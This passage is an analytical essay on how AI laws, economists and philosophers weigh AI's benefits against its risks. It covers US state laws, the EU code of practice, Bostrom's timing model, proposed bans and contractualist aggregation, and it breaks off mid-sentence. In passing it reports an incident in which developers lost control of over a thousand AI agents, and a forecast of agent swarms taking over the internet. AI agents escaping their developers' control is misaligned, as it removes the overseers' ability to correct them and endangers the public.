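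California's 2025 law on companion chatbots is a partial exception. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count gives little indication of how many people the chatbots harmed or helped.

### The European Union's test of scale

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Under Article 3, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes companies that build products on a model. Recital 110 adds that systemic risks increase with a model's reach. A thousand scattered deaths could therefore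 count, as could discrimination that affects millions of people slightly.

The words "specific to" narrow the definition considerably. If an older model gives equally dangerous medical advice, a company could argue that the danger does not come from advanced capabilities and so is not systemic. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft of the EU's code of practice, argued for a broader view that would cover failures of widely used systems, such as the worldwide computer outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike.

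The final code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute) requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks and consider examples that include risks to public mental health.

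Signatories have a much lower threshold for reporting serious incidents than companies in the United States. If a company finds or reasonably suspects that its model led to one person's death, even indirectly, it has 10 days to tell the EU's AI Office. For serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, it has 15 days. If companies recognised the connection, the AI Office would receive reports of the deaths from medical advice, which California and New York would miss.

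### Whether benefits can make a risk acceptable

Before releasing a model, signatories must decide whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. If any is not, they cannot release the model until they have reduced it. For each of the four named risks, a signatory defines tiers based on what a model can do and adds a safety margin for errors and future changes. It must then justify how its tiers keep the overall risk acceptable, but it chooses how to combine the separate risks.

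This is closer to a total than anything in the American laws, but it has two gaps. First, a tier based only on capabilities stays the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. Companies may add risk estimates to their tiers, and the code lists the number of users among the possible sources of risk, but an estimate can be as vague as "moderate". Second, the overall risk covers one model at a time, so acceptable risks from several companies could still add up to too much. The AI Office receives every signatory's report, so it can notice this more easily than any company.

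The acceptance rules don't mention benefits, but companies can consider them, because the rules require companies to consider "at least" the results of their risk analysis. The code's instructions on interpretation weigh against this, since companies must read every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Benefits appear in the introduction, where signatories agree to encourage precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful medical abilities. The most natural reading is that benefits can influence how a company reduces a risk, but cannot excuse a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable. A company that disagreed would have to explain its reasoning to the AI Office, because its report must describe how it decided to proceed.

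### How lawmakers describe benefits

The California Legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that AI could benefit "Californians and the California economy", for example through better medicine, climate science and wildfire prevention. New York's legislature wrote nearly the same about New Yorkers. Both legislatures describe benefits for a whole state but define catastrophe per incident. California's legislature also wrote that AI policy should balance benefits against material risks, but New York's left that sentence out.

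The units for benefits and risks do not match, but correcting them would not change any decision about a release, because neither law requires anyone to weigh benefits against risks. The mismatch does affect the evidence that later decisions will rely on. Each new frontier model will come with a summary of its catastrophic risks, while the state collects much less information about small harms to many people. If legislators later try to strike the balance that California calls for, they may have little information about those smaller harms.

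The European code's stated objectives include improving the internal market, widening the use of trustworthy AI, supporting innovation and protecting against AI's harmful effects "in the Union". These objectives cover benefits and harms across the same population, the whole EU, but they quantify neither, so they are too vague for a calculation.

Hochul's statement at the signing, as Route Fifty quotes it, mentioned no benefits. She told New Yorkers that she cared about protecting them from the harms of AI and that the federal government did not. A reader could easily take this to include the harms a person is most likely to face, such as bad advice or fraud, which this law mostly leaves to other laws.

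### For and against the single-incident rule

A thousand people who need intensive care on the same night would overwhelm a city's hospitals. The same number spread over a year and a large country would add about three patients a day. Losses that arrive all at once can also overwhelm insurers and emergency services, so a government has good reason to prepare for them separately.

Large incidents are also easier to investigate. A company knows when one has happened, so its duty to report is clear. When harms are scattered, it may not know that its product was involved. OpenAI, for example, could not easily distinguish any suicides that ChatGPT caused from the roughly 72,000 a year expected among its users anyway. A narrow law is also easier to pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024. According to News From The States, he objected that it would hold even the "most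 basic functions" of large systems to strict standards.

Courts also have difficulty tracing scattered harms. This weakens the usual answer to the objection that small harms get left out, which is that victims can already sue. Suppose that a chatbot caused 1,000 additional suicides, for a total of 73,000. Judging by the statistics alone, the chance that it caused any particular death would be about 1.4%, and a civil claimant normally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. All 73,000 families could lose, even though the chatbot had caused 1,000 of the deaths. Some families would have better evidence, such as a transcript of the conversations, but others would have no evidence specific to their case.

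Other protections in SB 53 have the same limit. The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but leaves statements about everyday harms to consumer protection law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose public dangers resulting from a catastrophic risk, or certain violations of the law. An employee who discovers that a model is slowly harming thousands of people might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

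The arguments for the rule justify treating large incidents specially, but not leaving the rest uncounted. Legislators could keep the current definition and also require companies to estimate each model's total yearly harm, including harm from causes not on the list. This would be harder than meeting a 72-hour deadline, because companies would need comparison groups and data on what happened to their users.

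## Policy cost-benefit analyses of speeding up or delaying AI

Neither California nor New York requires anyone to weigh an AI model's benefits against its risks, but US federal agencies must weigh the benefits of their own major rules against the costs. Economists and philosophers have used similar methods to ask how much to spend on AI safety and how long to delay powerful systems. Most of these analyses measure benefits and costs in the same units. Their conclusions differ mainly because of different assumptions about whose lives count and what would happen without the policy.

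### The official method

A US agency must analyse the costs and benefits of any rule with an economic impact of $100 million or more a year, according to the website PolicyRisk. Agencies follow Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued a new version in 2023 but withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 original, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, OMB's director, Vought (2025), also restored the 1992 version of a related circular on federal programmes.

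Under the 2003 circular, an agency adds up the benefits and costs to everyone in the United States, compared with what would happen without the rule. It reports effects on people abroad separately. OMB also tells agencies to:

- hold a rule's side effects, good or bad, to the same standard of evidence as its intended effects
- estimate the probabilities of different outcomes if the rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year
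- work out how large an unmeasured effect would have to be to change the conclusion
- consider waiting for better information, and count any harm that waiting would cause
- describe separately who gains and who loses.

The main calculation counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, whereas the 2023 version let agencies give more weight to dollars going to people on low incomes. A catastrophe usually counts as its probability times its size, so the billion-user model's scattered deaths and its single rare catastrophe would have the same expected cost. An agency could show the difference only by reporting the range of outcomes.

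The European Commission published an official analysis of the AI Act with its original proposal in 2021. It estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk uses of AI would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025, but it described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights only in words. This mismatch in units makes the law look worse, because only the cost has a number. OMB's third instruction provides a way to compare the two. The EU has about 450 million residents, so the higher estimate comes to a little over €1 per resident, and the rules would be worth having if they prevented more than that much harm per resident. The Commission made its estimate before the EU added rules for general-purpose models, so it doesn't include the cost of those rules.

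### What a 1% risk of death is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a risk to one person. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which was more than a year's GDP per head when he wrote. For the whole country, a 1% risk to about 340 million people means 3.4 million expected deaths, or $34 trillion. That is again roughly a year's GDP. Counting per person does not make the risk look small here, because Jones also states what people would pay to avoid it per person.

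If the danger lies within the next two decades, $100,000 spread over that period is $5,000 a year. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

Much depends on how effective the spending is. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how much risk each dollar would remove, and worried that $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. At 1% of GDP, the United States would spend about $340 billion a year, or nearly $7 trillion over 20 years. Since each percentage point of risk is worth $34 trillion, the spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1% to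 0.8%, to be worth its cost. This estimate ignores growth and discounting, but safety researchers could try to assess whether the spending would achieve that reduction.

Jones also compares AI with COVID-19. He estimates that the United States "spent" about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 per person, more than ten times what the country gave up. The comparison supports substantial spending on AI risk, but it also suggests that governments spend far less than their own valuations imply.

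Multiplying the value of a life by the risk of death gives unrealistic answers when the risk is large. At $10 million a life, people should each pay $2 million to avoid a 20% risk of death, but most people don't have $2 million. Economists therefore model how much harder each further sacrifice becomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for AI that could raise economic growth to 30% a year. In its model, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a roughly 1% chance of disaster. That payment would eliminate the risk entirely, which no real programme can do, so it is closer to an upper limit on spending than to a budget.

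*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones, in which explosive growth is worth an existential risk only if people keep valuing extra consumption highly as they get richer, or if AI also greatly extends their lives. For most people, a tenth house is worth much less than the first, so growth alone may not compensate them for a serious risk of death. Extra years of life are easier to compare with that risk because both concern how long people live.

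### The argument that delay costs lives

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the predicted progress would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

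If that is right, delaying AI would lead to deaths, but far fewer than AI would prevent in total. Suppose AI would bring forward by 40 years the cure for a disease that kills a million people a year. AI would then save 40 million lives, and a one-year delay would reduce that number by one million. Using the 40 million figure to argue against a one-year pause would overstate the deaths it causes by a factor of 40.

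Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further. He considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and points out that 170,000 people die every day without it. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people alive today have 40 more years on average. If it works, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Building it now rather than never raises average life expectancy if the risk of failure, *x*, satisfies

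(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or *x* < 97%.

Both sides of this comparison are in years of life per person, over the same population, and Bostrom counts the deaths that happen without AI. There is no asymmetric aggregation. The 97% depends heavily on his assumptions, though. His formulas also give the other figures in this table:

| Life after superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97% |
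| 60 more years | 33% |
| 1,400 more years, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with each year twice as good as now | 72% |

Discounting makes such a difference because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without AI are worth about 18.

The average also doesn't show how people's interests conflict. With the same discounting, someone who expects to live ten more years could accept a risk of 76%, but someone who expects to live 70 more could accept only 31%. Bostrom recognises that old, ill and poor people have more reason to want an early launch.

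Most of his paper concerns how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer, since "now or never" is an unrealistic choice. He often finds it best to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In his basic model, if the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about three years.

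That model probably overstates the cost of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day are 62 million a year, or only about 0.75% of the world's population, because many people are young and unlikely to die soon. Putting 0.75% into his formula lengthens the best delay from about three years to eight and a half. Under his other assumptions, the true best delay would be slightly shorter than that, since the death rate rises as today's population ages.

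Another objection is that Bostrom considers only people alive today. In a forum post about the paper, he acknowledges that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. Including future generations could easily change the answer. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years with 130 million births a year, each percentage point of extinction risk would mean 1.3 billion fewer expected future lives, far more than the 62 million deaths in a year of delay. But including future generations does not automatically favour waiting, because superintelligence might also protect them from other dangers.

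In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's conclusion and calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom considers, but he thinks the gamble is much worse than Bostrom does.

Jones and Bostrom can both be right, because Jones compares safety spending with the risk it removes, while Bostrom compares an early launch with a later one. A government could spend 1% of GDP on safety and still decide against a long delay.

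### Bans that count only the worst case

People who want to stop AI can make the opposite mistake by counting the worst possible harm to humanity but not the benefits that everyone would lose. A recent proposal to check for this mistake is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, the act would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements.

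Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Because the definition depends on what a system can do, neither the probability of disaster nor the size of the benefits affects whether the system is legal. Depending on how courts read "a broad range", the ban might also cover models that people already use, and those people would then lose benefits they have now.

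Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement cited the Hugging Face incident, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents. The incident hurt nobody. It is evidence that developers can lose control of AI agents, but the case for a permanent ban depends on how likely much more capable agents are to cause a catastrophe.

When benefits and risks are both counted in lives, a two-year pause is much easier to defend than a permanent ban. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, a permanent ban is better for people alive today than an immediate launch only if the risk of extinction exceeds 97%. With 3% discounting, the threshold is 44%. If safety work would soon lower the risk, the ban also has to be better than waiting a few years and then launching. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore need either a very high estimate of the risk or an argument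 based on future generations. A two-year pause would lead to at most about 124 million additional deaths, assuming that every death in that period could otherwise have been prevented. It would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points.

A ban keeps more options open, because Congress can repeal it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Bostrom answers that a temporary ban may become permanent in practice, and that enforcing it worldwide might require an oppressive government. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely any of them are. Any requirement that critics of AI attach probabilities to their worst cases should also apply to critics of pauses.

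Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. The first finding in a draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences". The economic cost of a moratorium is easier to estimate than the value of superintelligence, but it is also easy to exaggerate.

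### Gross benefits and borrowed credit

Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on US data centres and the equipment inside them, according to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*. Calling that the benefit of the boom would be a mistake, since it is money that companies spend. Furman used an economic model from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to estimate how much smaller the economy would be without the boom:

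| Measure | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| All spending on data centres and their equipment | 2.5% |
| Spending above the 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% |
| Effect of that extra spending on GDP | 0.3% |
| Effect including the rise in AI-related shares | 0.6% |

The effect on GDP is small mainly because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which add to production in other countries. The boom itself has raised GDP by about $100 billion, roughly an eighth of the gross figure of $840 billion. Weighing the gross figure against the risks of AI would therefore overstate the gain in GDP about eightfold.

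Furman's estimate doesn't fully measure AI's benefits either. It leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which he considers "debatable and not large" so far, and GDP misses much of what people gain from free chatbots. He also cautions that this is only one model. If the boom and the stock market gains both disappeared, he would expect growth to fall by about half a percentage point in the next year, well short of a recession.

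A second error is to credit AI with improvements that came from something else. US productivity growth has picked up recently, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. Counting the whole increase as a benefit of AI would therefore mean using the wrong baseline.

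Frontier models can also get credit for benefits from other kinds of AI. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. But the trial tested a specialised system for reading mammograms. Hospitals could keep using it even if every frontier company stopped training new models, so the extra detections should not count as a benefit lost by pausing frontier development.

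### Delays of weeks

Amodei proposes much shorter delays than Sanders does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing down. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

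Amodei lists better medicine, science and quality of life, and less poverty, as benefits of AI, but doesn't quantify them. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he did not say how likely that was. He also thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

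Since neither side has a total, there is no mismatch to correct, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives an upper limit on the cost of each delay:

| Delay | Lives lost, at most | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 1 in 3,500 |
| Six weeks | 7.1 million | 1 in 1,200 |
| 90 days | 15 million | 1 in 540 |

The actual harm from the waiting period would be far smaller, because research would continue with older models. If the new model would have sped up research by a quarter, waiting 14 days to use it would set progress back by less than three days. Other companies would also keep working, so one company's delay would hardly postpone a cure that a rival was about to find.

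The same facts reduce the safety benefit. Like OpenAI's summer slowdown, a six-week delay at Anthropic mainly makes the company's own models safer. Anthropic says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number doesn't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented. Still, anyone who thinks this work lowers the risk even slightly should find the delay worthwhile, as long as it does not give a more dangerous developer the lead.

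### Assuming a race

Amodei's other reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, April 2025) criticises this kind of reasoning, particularly in military uses of AI. It argues that AI companies and safety organisations have used an assumed race with China to justify lower safety thresholds, producing a "skewed cost-benefit calculus".

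Assuming that a nation is in an AI race with a rival can affect both sides of a cost-benefit comparison. Winning is counted as a benefit to the whole nation and treated as too large to need measuring. The risks of proceeding look smaller because the rival would supposedly create them anyway. But soldiers and civilians bear the consequences if an unreliable military system selects the wrong target.

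Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who helped found modern risk analysis. Even during the nuclear arms race, Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to one death per 10,000 people a year, with a far lower target for new designs. He thought technical experts should estimate risks and let society decide how much to accept. In his view, autocracies focus too much on totals for society as a whole, while democracies also consider harm to each individual.

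They also argue that hasty adoption could weaken the United States, since AI models give enemies new ways to attack the military systems that use them. An analyst who counts national security as a benefit of moving fast should also subtract that damage from the total.

Their doubts about whether AI offers any real military advantage are less convincing now, because the software flaws that Mythos Preview found would be valuable to any army or intelligence agency. But even a real race would not determine how much risk to accept, or give AI companies the right to decide.

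The race with China also matters more for long delays than for short ones. Writing in *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports in his summary of Amodei's proposals that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If all of them delayed by six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A two-year pause would use up the whole lead unless China stopped as well.

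## When unequal treatment of benefits and harms can be defended

Under Circular A-4, a dollar of harm counts the same as a dollar of benefit, and Bostrom counts a year of life the same whether someone gains or loses it. Many philosophers object to such sums. Some deny that small gains to many people can ever outweigh one person's death, and others think imposing a risk on someone is worse than failing to help them. If they are right, benefits and harms sometimes deserve different treatment. But most of their arguments give harms more weight, so a company can't use them to justify adding up its benefits across a population while stating its risks per person.

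### Small chances taken many times

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Repetition matters as much as the number of people. Suppose engineers ignored any component with a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe. A hundred reactors with 1,000 such components each would run that risk 100,000 times a day, and we would expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

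Parfit reasons about benefits in the same way. He puts the chance that one vote in a large, closely contested state decides a US presidential election at about one in 100 million. If the better candidate would bring an average benefit of $100 to each of 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of that vote is $200, which is probably more than the cost of voting. By this reasoning, a company may add up gains of $50 each across a billion users, but it must also add up the one-in-a-million risks those users face.

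Some decision theorists propose ignoring outcomes that are improbable enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, mentions as one attraction that people could follow absolute moral rules without worrying about every tiny chance of breaking them. But anyone who sets such a cutoff has to say which chance it applies to, because the chance of a catastrophe might be below the cutoff for one query but far above it for a billion.

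Parfit also discusses effects that are too small to notice. In one of his cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse, and together they cause severe pain. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that inflicts great suffering, even if no victim could notice what he did. Shrader-Frechette (1987) disputes Parfit's arguments but agrees that we should not ignore such acts.

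Parfit says the same about two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Both acted wrongly, even though neither made a difference. Likewise, a marginal risk of zero does not excuse companies that offer identical unprotected models. Parfit again treats benefits in the same way, so a company that takes credit for what the whole industry achieves should also accept a share of the blame for the harm the industry does.

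### One man's agony and a football match

Even if small effects count, it doesn't follow that enough of them can outweigh something terrible. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes, or wait an hour for the match to end. If each viewer's disappointment were a millionth as bad as Jones's agony, two million viewers would together lose twice as much as he does. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching.

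In Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can object only on their own behalf, and no viewer has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's. *So severe and close restraint* describes how critics use this idea against cost-benefit analysis, which they say lets society sacrifice some people's interests for the greater benefit of others.

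Never adding up smaller harms also seems wrong. Many people would save a large number of strangers from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) therefore defends a middle position called limited aggregation. On this view, everyone who could benefit has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should then add up the strengths of the claims that count and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

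To decide which claims are strong enough, Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks what a person could permissibly put first. You may spend your own money to avoid paralysis rather than save a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. Paralysis therefore counts against death, and headaches do not. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students in London and members of a philosophers' mailing list:

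| | Enough headaches can outweigh one death | No number of headaches can |
|---|---|---|
| Enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death | 4.1% | 63.9% |
| No number of cases can | 0.8% | 31.2% |

Only about 5% thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve cautions that the sample is unlikely to represent even philosophers, but a public outcry in Oregon suggests that others also object to letting many small benefits outweigh saving a life. In 1990, officials there ranked treatments for poor patients by cost-effectiveness and put capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis.

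If the $50 that each user gains in the billion-user example is only a small convenience, then on Voorhoeve's view it cannot outweigh even one death, and counting benefits and harms in the same units would not justify the release. But an average of $50 may include some much larger benefits. Voorhoeve points out that a health service can have good reason to treat colds, because a few of them lead to life-threatening lung infections. Similarly, a few users may owe their lives to the model's medical advice, and their claims would count in full, as would the claim of a very poor user for whom $50 pays for essential treatment. A company that wants to rely on such benefits has to estimate how many people receive them, which it cannot do from the $50 billion total alone.

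Limited aggregation has an awkward consequence when there are more than two options. In an example from *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022), we can save one person from death, 100 from serious injury or a million from headaches. Suppose that headaches count against injuries but not against death. Each option is then worse than one of the others, because preventing the injuries is better than preventing the death, preventing the headaches is better than preventing the injuries, and preventing the death is better than preventing the headaches. Voorhoeve would prevent the injuries, because he thinks the headaches don't count when we could prevent a death instead, but this makes the choice depend on an option that nobody takes. Mann rejects his solution and proposes a different one.

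### Judging a risk before or after the harm

Jones is certain to suffer if nobody helps him, whereas most of the harms in a release decision are risks. Contractualists disagree about how to handle risk. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the disagreement using an example from Johann Frick's article "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines:

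| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed |
| 2 | Every child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 whom doctors can already identify die |

Ex post contractualists judge a policy by its results. Vaccine 2 will kill no one itself, but about 1,000 children will die because it fails to protect them. Each of those children has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the doctors should choose Vaccine 1.

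Ex ante contractualists, including Frick, judge a choice by each person's prospects beforehand. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 2 then gives every child an expected 9.99, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick Vaccine 2, and Frick argues that the doctors should therefore pick it for all of them. On this view, they should not pick Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 1, because 1,000 identifiable children would get nothing from Vaccine 3. Scanlon took the ex post view, but Rüger reports that Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick.

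The ex ante view is the best philosophical support for counting per person. In the billion-user example, each user gains $50 and faces a risk valued at $13. The company could tell every user that the release was in their interest, even though about 1,000 of them will die each year. The ex post view seems too strict. As Zameska explains, the full outcome counts on this view regardless of its probability, which makes it hard to justify any convenience that might one day kill someone.

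However, the ex ante argument supports comparing a one-in-a-million risk only with $50, not with $50 billion, because no user gains $50 billion.

Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the others. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, disfiguring the people inside and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view you should let one person die. Rüger finds no reason why opaque glass should make a moral difference.

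Averages can hide people at high risk in the same way. Suppose that all 1,000 deaths in the billion-user example occur among a million users with a history of psychosis. Each of them faces a one-in-1,000 risk of death, valued at $13,000, in return for $50. A company that had never looked for such a group could still truthfully report an average risk of one in a million. Frick accepts limits on what we should spend to find out who is at risk. But a company that could have identified these users cheaply cannot honestly claim that the release was in everyone's interest.

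Contractualists also have to add up the risks that one person faces from many sources. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) sees serious problems in his original formulation of the theory, but still thinks we should judge general principles, partly because small effects of many people's actions can add up to a serious burden on one person. A principle that permits one product to impose a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death also permits a thousand products to do so. Together they would expose each person to a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, which is ten times HSE's limit for the public and adds up to about 5% over fifty years. So even someone who refuses to add up harms across people cannot judge an AI system only by its risk per query.

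### People who never use the model

The ex ante argument fails when people bear a risk without sharing in the gain. Suppose again that the one-in-a-million risk falls on all eight billion people and only a billion of them use the model. Each user has a net gain of $37 and each of the seven billion non-users has a net loss of $13, so the company can no longer tell everyone that the release was in their interest.

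Frick's theory does not automatically forbid such a release, because it tells us to satisfy the strongest individual claim. A user would lose $37 if the company withheld the model, and a non-user loses only $13 if it doesn't. But there are seven times as many non-users:

| Test | Users | Non-users | Does the release pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects to gain | $37 gain each | $13 loss each | No |
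| Strongest individual claim wins | $37 | $13 | Yes |
| Largest total wins | $37 billion gain | $91 billion loss | No |

Limited aggregation would probably give the same answer as the total for these expected amounts, since $13 is close enough to $37 to count. A company could still argue for the middle row, but it would have to explain to non-users why it doesn't matter how many of them there are, and stop citing the number of its users as a reason for release.

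### Consent and imposed risks

Erman (2018) notes that moral philosophers have mostly discussed outcomes that are certain and left risk to decision theorists. Sven Ove Hansson is an exception. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he starts from the principle that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. Taken literally, this would forbid driving, so he permits risks that are part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but most people are better off with roads than without them.

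Hansson holds that large benefits to other people are not enough to justify exposing someone to a risk. An AI company could argue that non-users gain indirectly, such as through cheaper medicines, but it would need evidence that the people at risk are among those who gain.

Consent can make a harm count for less. We worry less about a climber who chooses a dangerous route than about a hiker below who is hit by falling rocks. Scanlon says choice matters in promising because it protects people from commitments they do not want. If the same is true of risks, clicking "I agree" means little for a user who doesn't know the risk or an employee who has to use the model at work, and nothing for someone who has never used the model.

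Another question is what the company owes the victims. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, ex ante contractualists cannot explain why people harmed by a useful but risky practice should be compensated. If the risk was in a victim's interest beforehand, the victim seems to have no complaint, yet most of us think victims deserve something. If only users are at risk, paying $13 million for each of the 1,000 deaths would cost each user $13 and leave them $37 better off. If everyone is at risk, compensation would cost more than the users' total gain.

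### Causing harm and failing to help

Most people believe that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with that patient's organs. Scanlon considers a less violent case from Parfit, in which White would gain many more years of life from one of Grey's organs than Grey would lose by giving it up. He thinks Grey may keep it. If other people could claim our organs whenever they would benefit more, none of us could rely on keeping them, and we have strong reasons to want that security. People who don't use AI can make a similar argument about their safety.

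This distinction matters for Bostrom's comparison of an early launch with a later one. Deaths from disease during a delay happen because a cure came too late, while deaths in an AI catastrophe happen because of something a company built. In the previous section, a two-year pause had to lower the risk of extinction by 1.5 percentage points to break even. If each death that AI causes counts as much as ten deaths that AI fails to prevent, a reduction of 0.15 points would be enough.

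It is not always clear whether someone has done harm or only allowed it. When a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the company has helped to cause the deaths, but the terrorist has done the killing. A government that bans a medical chatbot is stopping people from getting help, which seems worse than declining to pay for it.

### Irreversible and simultaneous losses

Irreversibility matters, but it may not need a special weight. Suppose a new model is equally likely to bring a net benefit of $10 billion a year or a net harm of $8 billion a year, for ten years. If the company publishes the weights, it can never take them back, and the expected value is

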